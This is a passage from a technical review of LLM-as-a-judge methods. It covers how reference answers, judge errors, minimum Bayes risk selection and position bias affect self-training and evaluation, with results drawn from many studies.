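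One MBPP exercise asks for a function that adds two lists. Mistral assigned the reference solution a log probability of −84.3 and its own solution −36.6, although both do the same computation. Style explains only part of this gap, because the reference stores the result in an extra variable, and each additional token lowers the total log probability.

On GSM8K, 49.5% of the S3FT targets were the model's own answers, 42.1% were paraphrases and 8.4% were references. On MBPP, where the model failed more often, the shares were 30.2%, 32.4% and 37.4%. A model has little to learn from an answer it would have given already, so the new skill probably comes mostly from the paraphrases and references, while the model's own answers help preserve its other abilities. Gupta and colleagues did not train on the model's own answers alone, which would have tested this.

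### What each error does to the training data

If the judge wrongly accepts the model's answer in step 2, the incorrect answer becomes the training target even though the dataset contains the right one. In step 4, a garbled paraphrase becomes the target if the judge wrongly accepts it.

A false rejection does less harm than a false acceptance. It replaces a good answer with a paraphrase or, if the judge rejects that too, with the reference, so the content stays right but the wording is less like the model's own. A judge that rejected everything would turn S3FT into ordinary fine-tuning, so the second row of the table shows roughly the worst result of an overly strict judge, while the harm from a lenient one has no such limit.

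Mistral's 86% accuracy on NQ counts false acceptances and false rejections together. It accepted 66% of the model's own answers for training. If it misjudged 14% of all the answers, the share of those training targets that were wrongly accepted could range from zero, if every error was a false rejection, to about 21%, if every error was a false acceptance.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately for a judge of similar accuracy. When grading GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes against official reference answers, the judge agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, including some that were consistent with the reference but less specific, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. If a developer used this judge as a filter, about 1.4% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

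In reinforcement learning, a false rejection withholds the reward for a right answer. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which correcting a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. False acceptances do more harm than false rejections, even at the same *J*. In a coding experiment with *J* fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 with a clean checker.

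### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

When a judge decides whether a candidate answer matches a reference, its verdict should depend only on those two answers, not on what it would have answered itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving judges false references. They drew about 3,450 questions from four factual question sets. Each question had its original reference and a false one, and GPT-4o wrote a candidate sentence to match each. Every judge saw all four combinations of reference and candidate and was told to grade against the reference, so the correct verdict was to accept a candidate only if it matched, even when the reference was false.

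Some false references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. Lee and colleagues kept only those that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. The table shows how many points of accuracy six of the thirteen judges lost on general questions (NQ-Open) and science questions (SciQ) when the false reference replaced the original.

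| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 5.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 5.8 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Most judges were over 90% accurate with the original references, so these are large drops on an easy task. Size did not reduce the drop. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 23.7 points on NQ-Open with random references, about as many as the 72-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 lost almost no accuracy, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary one.

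Judges usually failed by rejecting candidates that matched the reference. With random references on NQ-Open, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of such candidates. Some judges also made the opposite error. On SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77% of the candidates that gave the original answer, although the reference now contained a different answer.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges fall back on their own knowledge. The loss of accuracy almost vanished when the replacement reference was the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instructions. The loss was larger when the false reference named a famous person, and smaller for questions whose answers change quickly, which a model is likely to know less about. In one example, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but GPT-4o marked the candidate wrong because the answer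 should be Shere Khan.

A developer might welcome that verdict, since the judge has caught a wrong reference. It is more worrying when the judge contradicts a correct reference, but the experiment is somewhat reassuring about this case. In the test that used the judge's own answers, the original reference also contradicted the judge, yet accuracy was about the same with either. Disagreement alone does not seem to cause the failure, which may occur only when the reference contradicts something the judge is confident about. A model judging its own answers would therefore be most at risk where it is confidently wrong.

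Changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. With random references, an instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ. Adding worked examples of swapped references left losses of 33.3 and 49.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the losses to 40.3 and 66.2, and a majority vote over several lines of reasoning did no better. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to contradict the reference. With plausible references, reasoning helped, reducing the loss from 13.0 to 8.1 points on NQ-Open. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on cases where the reference conflicts with the model's own knowledge, but they did not try it.

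A judge can also rely too heavily on the reference. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) examined judges of tool use, where the reference is a correct sequence of calls to outside programs. Among Gemini-2.5-Pro's attempts at hard tasks, it found 1,322 cases in which a judge excused a flaw when it saw the reference but graded the same attempt more accurately without it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also identifies anchoring to the reference as the clearest failure it tested in physics grading.

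### When the reference is incomplete

A judge that follows the reference will still reject a right answer that the reference leaves out. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often this happens on 624 factual answers that people had checked against the facts. A yes-or-no judge with reference answers wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. For example, the reference for a question about where a river begins and ends gave only the end.

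A second sample, from a public dataset whose labels depend on agreement with references, showed the same imbalance. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong were factually right, while only about 4% of those marked right were wrong. The same problem affected the earlier experiment from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which used a model's own wrong answers as references. Those answers had to be verified again because, as Gupta and Joshi report, 16.4% turned out to be right.

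A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, while a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Feng and colleagues designed their grader, FactForm, around this asymmetry. It gives full marks to an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a false statement about what was asked. Otherwise, it checks the answer against a short note of facts from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the answer cannot influence the evidence. If the note is not enough to decide, the judge may use its own knowledge, but even a confident "correct" then earns only 0.75 for that part of the score.

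On newly labelled answers, FactForm gave right answers an average score of 0.918 out of 1, compared with 0.802 for a yes-or-no judge with references alone. But it also gave wrong answers more credit, 0.073 on average compared with 0.027. Feng and colleagues did not use either grader for training, but the better choice seems to depend on the training method. If the average scores are read as acceptance rates, FactForm has a *J* of about 0.85 and the simpler judge about 0.78, which favours FactForm as a reward in reinforcement learning. If half the candidates are right, however, about 7% of the answers FactForm accepts would be wrong, compared with 3% for the simpler judge. The simpler judge may therefore be the safer filter for S3FT, where a false acceptance does the most damage.

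FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer, and it was less accurate than the simpler judge on answers labeled correct in the dataset. A developer with complete references may gain nothing from it.

### When the judge writes the reference itself

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to make better use of what the judge knows by having it answer the question first, then putting its answer into the judging prompt as the reference. They tested eleven judges on 21 tasks, with candidates from three other models.

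Without a reference, the judges' main weakness was leniency. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the share of candidates they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share. Even on questions they could answer, they often missed a candidate's mistake. Their F1 scores for identifying wrong candidates on these questions ranged from 0.46 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. With their own answer as the reference, they scored between 0.78 and 0.97.

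On questions the judge got wrong, the method made judging worse, because the judge penalised correct candidates for differing from its own wrong answer. On MMLU Pro, the method helped overall only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

A simple calculation shows what changes when the policy judges itself. Suppose that, on a given question, the model writes a right reference with probability $g$, and the judge accepts a candidate only if it matches. Right candidates then pass with probability $g$. A wrong candidate passes only if the reference is wrong too and contains the same mistake. If $m$ is the probability that two wrong answers agree, then

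$$J = g - (1-g)\,m$$

Suppose the model is right 40% of the time. If its mistakes vary and $m$ is 0.05, *J* is 0.37 and the signal is still useful. If it makes the same mistake every time, $m$ is 1 and *J* is −0.2, so training pushes the policy towards the mistake. The judges in *Do Before You Judge* graded other models' answers. A self-judge shares its misconceptions with the policy, so its $m$ is likely to be higher than theirs.

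Experiments that use the policy's most common answer as the reference show both outcomes. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of these references were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong reference. In another, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising. The formula predicts this if the policy settles on one answer per question and $m$ rises towards 1.

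S3FT would be especially vulnerable to a confident mistake in a self-written reference. Candidates with the same mistake would pass the test and become training targets. Correct candidates would fail, and the mistaken reference or a paraphrase of it would replace them.

Correcting the rewards for a known error rate does not help, because the errors are not random. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed on references drawn from a model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates, and that only rechecking the references worked. This check can be automatic. In one set of mathematics experiments, the most common answer counted as the reference only if the proof checker Lean confirmed it, and training then matched the results of training with a real answer key for three models.

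## Ranking open-ended candidates with a reference answer

Many prompts have more than one good answer. Suppose a prompt asks for directions for a visitor going from the station to an office, and the reference describes the walk over the bridge. One candidate describes the same walk but leaves out a turn. Another gives an accurate bus route. A yes-or-no test of whether each candidate matches the reference would reject both, including the useful bus route. A developer can instead show the judge the reference and ask which candidate is better, but the instructions then need to specify how much weight to give similarity to the reference.

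### Evidence or target

Shi, Liu and colleagues wrote two prompts for this kind of comparison in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). With *RefEval*, the judge decides which candidate follows the instruction better, using the reference to check facts and to see what a good answer looks like. With *RefMatch*, the judge decides which candidate is more similar to the reference, although shared wording does not count if the candidate fails the instruction. A judge using RefMatch would probably favour the incomplete walk, while one using RefEval could still choose the bus route. The prompts differ in degree, because a judge using RefEval must also consider how closely a candidate matches the reference and mark down content that goes beyond it.

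Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs of answers, with human preferences as ground truth. GPT-4o wrote the references, and eleven weaker open models judged every pair in both orders. The table shows the judges' average accuracy as a percentage. LLMBar tests instruction-following, and in its adversarial half the worse answer is superficially appealing, for example because it has a livelier tone. MT-Bench contains conversations, InstruSum contains summaries written to specific instructions, and the HREF subset mixes classification, question answering, extraction, writing and rewriting.

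| Prompt | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt, no reference | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| Older prompt, judge's own reference | 84.6 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Older prompt, GPT-4o's reference | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
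| RefMatch | 84.6 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| RefEval | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

The older prompt gave little guidance on how to use a reference, and adding GPT-4o's reference to it raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. With that prompt, GPT-4o's references were barely better than the ones the judges wrote themselves. RefEval scored 5.4 points higher than the reference-free prompt from the same study. The judges seem to need explicit instructions to benefit much from a good reference.

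RefEval helped weak judges most. Compared with the reference-free prompt, it raised Mistral-Nemo from 63.7% to 73.2%, Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 71.8% to 79.4%. Llama-3.1-70B, which already scored 85.6%, gained 0.3 points. Shi and colleagues describe a significant improvement for every judge, but in their results Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. Size does not fully explain the gains, since Gemma-2-9B is close in size to Llama-3.1-8B but gained 4.9 points, from a starting score of 80.8%.

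A plausible reason is that the reference supplies knowledge a strong judge already has. With references it had written itself, GPT-4o scored 87.6% using RefEval and 84.6% using RefMatch, compared with 86.8% without a reference. Better references may still help a strong judge. After an expert corrected some of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial set, its accuracy there rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the expert corrected only 23 references, all from cases GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the corrections were unlikely to lower its score.

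References from weaker models can also help, but inconsistently. On four of the datasets, references by Tulu-2-7B raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 71.0% to 73.1%, close to the 73.5% it reached with GPT-4o's, but moved Llama-3.1-70B only from 83.2% to 83.4%. References by the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo helped the stronger judge slightly more, raising Llama-3.1-70B to 85.0% and Qwen-2.5-7B to 72.6%. Missing knowledge may therefore not fully explain why references help, since Mistral-Nemo was a much weaker judge than Llama-3.1-70B.

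### Training on reference-guided comparisons

Small models that judge their own outputs are in the range where references help most. Shi and colleagues tested whether better judging leads to better training, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with only basic instruction tuning. They took 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of instructions, and paid about 40 dollars for DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, to write a reference for each. The procedure had four steps:

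1. The model trains on the references directly, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
2. The resulting model writes five candidates for each prompt.
3. The same model, as self-judge, compares all ten pairs of candidates with RefEval. Each candidate's score is its average result.
4. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair for DPO.

This took 600,000 comparisons. A control run differed only in using the reference-free prompt in step 3, so comparing the two runs can separate the sources of the gain. The scores are percentages on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

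| | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Gain from imitating the references | +28.9 | +15.1 | +34.4 | +33.1 |
| Further gain from self-judging without them | +13.6 | +11.6 | +16.3 | +15.3 |
| Further gain from showing them to the judge | +5.6 | +4.9 | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| Final model | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

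Imitation produced between 48% and 65% of the total gain, and showing the references to the judge produced between 5% and 16%. For Qwen on Arena-Hard, the gain from showing the references was 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The control's self-judge had already trained on the references in step 1, so the gains from showing them measure only what a reference adds during judging.

That addition brought the self-judge level with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on outside feedback. From the same starting point, DPO with ArmoRM's scores reached 73.9 and 58.6 for Llama and 66.8 and 72.2 for Qwen. Scoring candidates by the words they share with the reference worked much worse. On AlpacaEval it scored only two or three points above plain imitation, so the self-judge was doing more than detecting overlap.

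Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama run with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker writer than DeepSeek-V3. Imitation now added 3.7 points on AlpacaEval instead of 28.9. Showing the references to the judge still added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain is hard to explain, since the final score of 58.3 was almost the same as with DeepSeek's references, while the reference-free control gained only one point over imitation. They take the results as evidence that the method does not depend on a frontier model's references, but the large Arena-Hard gain could also mean that the control run went badly.

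GPT-4 Turbo graded AlpacaEval and GPT-4o graded Arena-Hard, each by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4's. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 and 94.9 on these benchmarks, so the graders rate answers like DeepSeek's highly. Imitating DeepSeek moves the policy towards such answers, as does a self-judge that rewards resemblance to them, so some of the gain may be stylistic. However, for both models, the reference-guided run improved substantially on the control in coding and mathematics, where style should matter less. On creative tasks, the benefit was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen.

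### When a reference misleads

The next experiment had less favourable results. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for factual errors in 310 news summaries from FRANK, a dataset in which human annotators labelled each sentence as accurate or not. The summaries contained 320 sentences with errors and 312 without. The judge saw the summary alone, with the original article, with a correct summary written by a person, or with both.

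| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Accurate sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the reference alone did not help, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two repeats of the conditions with a reference gave almost the same figures. The likely cause is that two good summaries of an article contain different facts. When a candidate includes a true fact that the reference leaves out, a judge that relies on the reference finds no support for it and reports an error. The judge apparently did this even when it also had the article, which contained the supporting passage.

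Lee and colleagues found the reverse, with judges overriding the reference in favour of their own knowledge. They tested only question answering and do not claim that the failure carries over to summaries or dialogue.

The result was very different for HaluEval, the single-answer questions described earlier. A reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, compared with 0.852 when the judge had a text containing the relevant facts. Because right candidates repeat the reference, the share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the text, a much smaller lead.

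*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes from the two results that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms "where it is one acceptable output among many". The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset of each kind and a single judge, and the HaluEval run was exploratory.

In Shi and colleagues' tests on InstruSum, which also consists of summaries, RefEval scored 74.5% and the reference-free prompt 71.0%, so the rule that references lower accuracy has exceptions. The results still fit a weaker version of the rule, because the gain was about half the 7.3 points on HREF, from which Shi and colleagues had left out brainstorming and open questions. With the older prompt, GPT-4o's references added only half a point on InstruSum. When GPT-4o was the judge, RefEval scored slightly lower on InstruSum than the reference-free prompt, 80.7% against 81.0%.

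A reference seems to become less useful as the range of good answers widens, but whether it does harm may depend on what the judge is asked. On FRANK, the judge had to decide whether each sentence was wrong, and it could mark a sentence wrong just because the reference lacked a fact. On InstruSum, the judge only had to rank two summaries. If both contain facts that the reference omits, both look worse by about the same amount, and the judge can still rank them correctly. This would make references safer for building preference pairs than for filtering out bad answers.

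Ranking can still count against the bus route, though, because only that candidate departs from the reference. A policy trained on many such pairs would learn to give the walking route. References from different models might reduce this problem, since one of them could mention the bus. Shi and colleagues had their judges compare each pair several times, using a different model's reference each time, and combined the decisions by vote. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.3% with five.

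### An unstable reward from a reference

Comparisons can make a poor reward even when the reference is the true outcome. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. The developers had recorded the real responses, so they tried a reward much like RefMatch. A judge compared the real response with two predictions, one from the current policy and one from the policy before reinforcement learning. The current policy received a reward of 1 if its prediction was closer to the real response and 0 otherwise.

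Training with this reward converged slowly. A single yes-or-no result carries little information, and when both predictions were plausible but differed in surface form, the judge's preference became unstable and added noise to the updates. The fixed opponent may also limit learning, because once the policy reliably beats this earlier version of itself, nearly all its candidates earn a reward of 1, and an algorithm that compares rewards within a group has almost no differences to learn from.

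The developers got stable training by instead having a judge score each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the prompts, a program also checked the prediction, and they combined the two signals in a ratio of nine to one. Shi and colleagues avoided some of the instability by averaging several comparisons per candidate and training only on the best and worst of five, the pair least likely to be close in quality.

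### Candidates as references for one another

Without an outside reference, a developer can use the other candidates. *Minimum Bayes risk* selection, a method from machine translation, treats each candidate in turn as a reference for the others and keeps the one with the highest average score. For candidate $y_i$ out of $N$, the score is

$$s(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

where $u(y_i, y_j)$ is the score that the judge gives $y_i$ when $y_j$ is the reference. If $u$ is 1 for the same final answer and 0 otherwise, this amounts to a majority vote. In the train example, A and B agree with each other and with nobody else, so each scores 1/3, while C and D score 0. With a judge's ratings in place of exact matches, the method also works where no two candidates are the same.

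Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared this method, minimum Bayes risk, with best-of-N selection, in which the same judge scores each candidate without a reference. Five Llama models wrote 30 candidates per prompt. The main judge was a separate model, Prometheus-2-7B, trained to grade answers from 1 to 5. The baseline was a single answer generated by always taking the most probable next token. Best-of-N raised the average AlpacaEval score by 1.7 points over this baseline, and minimum Bayes risk raised it by 3.6.

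In two of the combinations, the policy judged its own candidates. GPT-4o then graded the selected answers to MT-Bench questions out of 10. Llama-3-8B scored 7.54 with a single answer, 7.60 when it picked its best candidate without a reference (best-of-N) and 7.80 with minimum Bayes risk. Llama-3-70B scored 8.29, 8.35 and 8.52. Most of the gain from sampling 30 answers therefore came from using them as references when the policy was its own judge. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, but minimum Bayes risk had a higher average score across the five policies than best-of-N with every judge.

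Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Their judges may score poorly without a reference, and even a flawed reference may help. Averaging over many references also evens out the judge's mistakes, whereas best-of-N relied on one score per candidate. The averaging takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to score every pair of candidates.

Similarity measures that need less computation can replace the judge. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) combines word overlap with the distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. In Wu and colleagues' test, word overlap alone raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.3 points, while embeddings alone lowered it by 1.4. They suspect that embeddings are too coarse to separate answers that mean nearly the same thing.

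Selection by minimum Bayes risk also produced better training data. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B and 13B basic instruction tuning, then ran three rounds of DPO, each with 3,000 new prompts and 12 candidates per prompt. Prometheus chose the best and worst candidates. The 7B model's AlpacaEval score rose from 5.2 to 8.9, compared with 6.4 when the same judge chose them without references. The 13B model's rose from 8.2 to 15.3, compared with 12.8. Training the 7B model to imitate only the winning candidates raised its score to just 6.5. The improvements were generally larger for writing than for reasoning tasks, perhaps because most of the training prompts asked for writing.

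The method rewards the typical answer, which is good only if most of the candidates are good. If seven of eight notes describe the walk and one gives a quicker bus route, the bus route will probably score lowest and become the rejected answer. A mistake that most candidates share can score well for the same reason. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how much the source of agreement matters on tasks with right answers. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, taking the most common answer from one model was right 36.7% of the time, and letting a model score its own candidates was right 30.0% of the time. Choosing the answer on which different models agreed was right 56.7% of the time. Different models are less likely to share a misconception, so a developer with access to several could use their answers as the references.

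### One reference from many samples

A model can also merge its candidates into a new answer and use that as the reference. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) does this for HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which several replies may be acceptable. The policy writes eight candidates. A frozen copy of the original policy reads them, reconciles their differences and writes a single reply. The frozen copy does not see the user's question, which keeps it from writing a ninth answer instead.

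The frozen copy then turns this reply into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o, a separate judge, checks each candidate against these criteria, and the candidate's reward is the share of them it meets. Unlike a comparison of whole texts, this method does not penalise a candidate for wording or order. It can still penalise good advice that conflicts with a criterion, and it gives no credit for good advice that no criterion covers.

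Jayalath and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO and tested them on 500 other conversations, where GPT-4o judged the replies by criteria that physicians had written. They compared their reward with two others. One came from a judge that decided whether a candidate was equivalent to the merged reply, and the other used the physicians' criteria during training too.

| Reward | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
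|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Equivalent to the merged reply | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Criteria from the merged reply | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Physicians' criteria | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Training with the strict equivalence test made Llama worse than before training, even though the test used the same reference answer as the criteria. Here too, the harm came from treating one acceptable answer as the only acceptable one.

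When the frozen copy wrote criteria from the question alone, Llama reached 0.34, so about half of its improvement from the criteria did not depend on the merged reply. Training Llama to imitate the merged replies directly left it at 0.28. Using GPT-4o for both the reward and the final test is a weakness, because a policy that had learned to match GPT-4o's preferences would do better on both.

One variant came closer to self-judging by using the original Llama 3.1 8B to check the criteria for a policy trained from that same model. The trained policy scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 when Llama 3.3 70B checked the criteria. These two scores cannot be compared with those in the table because a different model did the final grading. They show that a stronger judge helps, but not how much the policy would gain from judging itself.

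Unlike selection, merging can produce a better answer than any of the candidates. On MATH-500, which has an answer key, Qwen3 4B was right 85% of the time when it merged eight samples, compared with 81% for the most common answer. With only one sample, it was right 80% of the time, barely better than the sample's own 79%, so the improvement came from having several attempts to reconcile. On about 1% of questions, the merged answer was right even though all eight samples were wrong.

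However, merging helps only when the candidates disagree. As training improves the policy, its eight candidates become more alike, until the merged reply is hardly better than any one of them. Jayalath and colleagues found that their models stopped improving at about that point.

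## Position bias: the order in which candidates are shown

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. As a policy's candidates become more alike, the judge has fewer differences to go on, so their order, though irrelevant, can more easily decide the comparison. In the train example, candidates A and B both give the right answer, so a judge that favours the first position may choose whichever comes first.

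### The swap test

To detect position bias, a developer can have the judge make each comparison twice, with the candidates in opposite orders. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this *swap test* to measure two things. *Consistency* is the share of pairs in which the same candidate wins in both orders. *Direction* is whether the judge favours the candidate shown first or last in the remaining pairs.

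Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of candidates in both orders. The same candidate wins both times in 70 pairs, whichever candidate is shown first wins both times in 25, and whichever is shown second wins both times in 5. The judge is 70% consistent and favours the first position. A judge with counts of 70, 15 and 15 is equally consistent but favours neither position. A developer who only counted wins for the candidate shown first would get exactly 50% for this second judge and might call it unbiased, although the order decides 30 of its 100 pairs.

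A judge that answers partly at random will also fail the swap test, so Shi and colleagues repeated some prompts unchanged to measure the randomness. Repetition cannot replace the swap, though. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21, even though it almost always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1).

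### Why close candidates suffer most

A simple model treats the verdict as a contest between quality and position:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(d + b)$$

Here $d$ is the quality lead of the answer shown first (negative if that answer is worse), and $b$ is the judge's position offset (positive if the judge favours the answer shown first). Suppose the better answer leads by 0.5 and $b$ is 1. The better answer wins with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%, when it comes first, but only 38% when it comes second. With a lead of 2, the figures are 95% and 73%, so the better answer is likely to win in either order. The order changes the likely winner only when the offset is larger than the lead.

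Position bias is a particular risk in self-judging because the candidates are often close in quality. In more than 100,000 comparisons by 15 judges, Shi and colleagues found that consistency across orderings depended strongly on the quality gap and only weakly on length. But they calculated the gap from the judges' own win rates and counted inconsistent pairs as ties. Inconsistent judgments therefore make two models look closer in quality, so part of the relationship comes from how the gap was measured.

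Independent evidence supports this, but more weakly. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) compared research papers, using review scores to measure quality. Verdicts were slightly more consistent when the gap in scores was larger. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a harder set on which answers are objectively right or wrong. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench, so difficulty does not affect every judge the same way. *FiRE* (2026), which tested judges of translations, also concludes that difficulty and position bias are partly separate problems.

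### Position bias in current judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the candidate shown first. Current judges differ widely in the strength and direction of their bias.

Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins going to the candidate shown first departed from 50% on MT-Bench. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

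Small models of the kind common in self-judging experiments can do much worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the candidates changed the verdict in 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Randomness alone cannot explain the Llama3-8B figure, because a judge choosing at random would contradict itself in half of the pairs, or in two-thirds if a tie were a third, equally likely verdict.

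In *BayesJudge* (2026), Zhang, Meng and colleagues had three judges compare summaries from SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. The table shows how many verdicts changed when the two summaries swapped places. The last column gives the estimated position bias as the offset $b$ used above, which is twice the study's own parameter.

| Judge | First place won both times | Second place won both times | Other change | Offset $b$ |
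|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −4.7 |

DeepSeek's offset is close enough to zero that it may have no preference. These offsets mean that when two summaries are equally good and the judge does not call a tie, the second one wins about 55% of the time with DeepSeek, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Claude. If this analysis used 1,000 comparisons, as another in the same study did, swapping the order changed Claude's verdict in about 91% of them.

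Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small bias on MT-Bench, so a developer cannot assume that a bias measured on one task will be the same on another. The direction of the bias can also change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, the opposite of its preference on SummEval. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of advertising in chatbot answers, found no clear position bias in GPT-5.4, although Norman and colleagues had found one on MT-Bench. Most of the other judges in *LLMAdBench* favoured the second version, while Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first. These studies also used different prompts, so the task may not be the only cause of the differences.

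### The order of the options in a rubric

Position bias can also affect pointwise scoring, where the judge sees only one candidate, because the rubric is itself a list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (February 2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues showed that judges favour scores at certain places in that list. They tested six open models on four datasets, with five-point rubrics in ten different orders. Five orders rotated the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and five rotated its reverse, so every score appeared twice in every place. Without position bias, a judge would choose the score in each place 20% of the time.

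On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option more often, at 27.8% against 16.8% for the last, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Changing the number of options did not remove the bias, but for most judges it was weakest with three or five, which is another drawback of finer scales.

If the judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found this effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion they tested. With Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval, moving a criterion to a different place changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of five.

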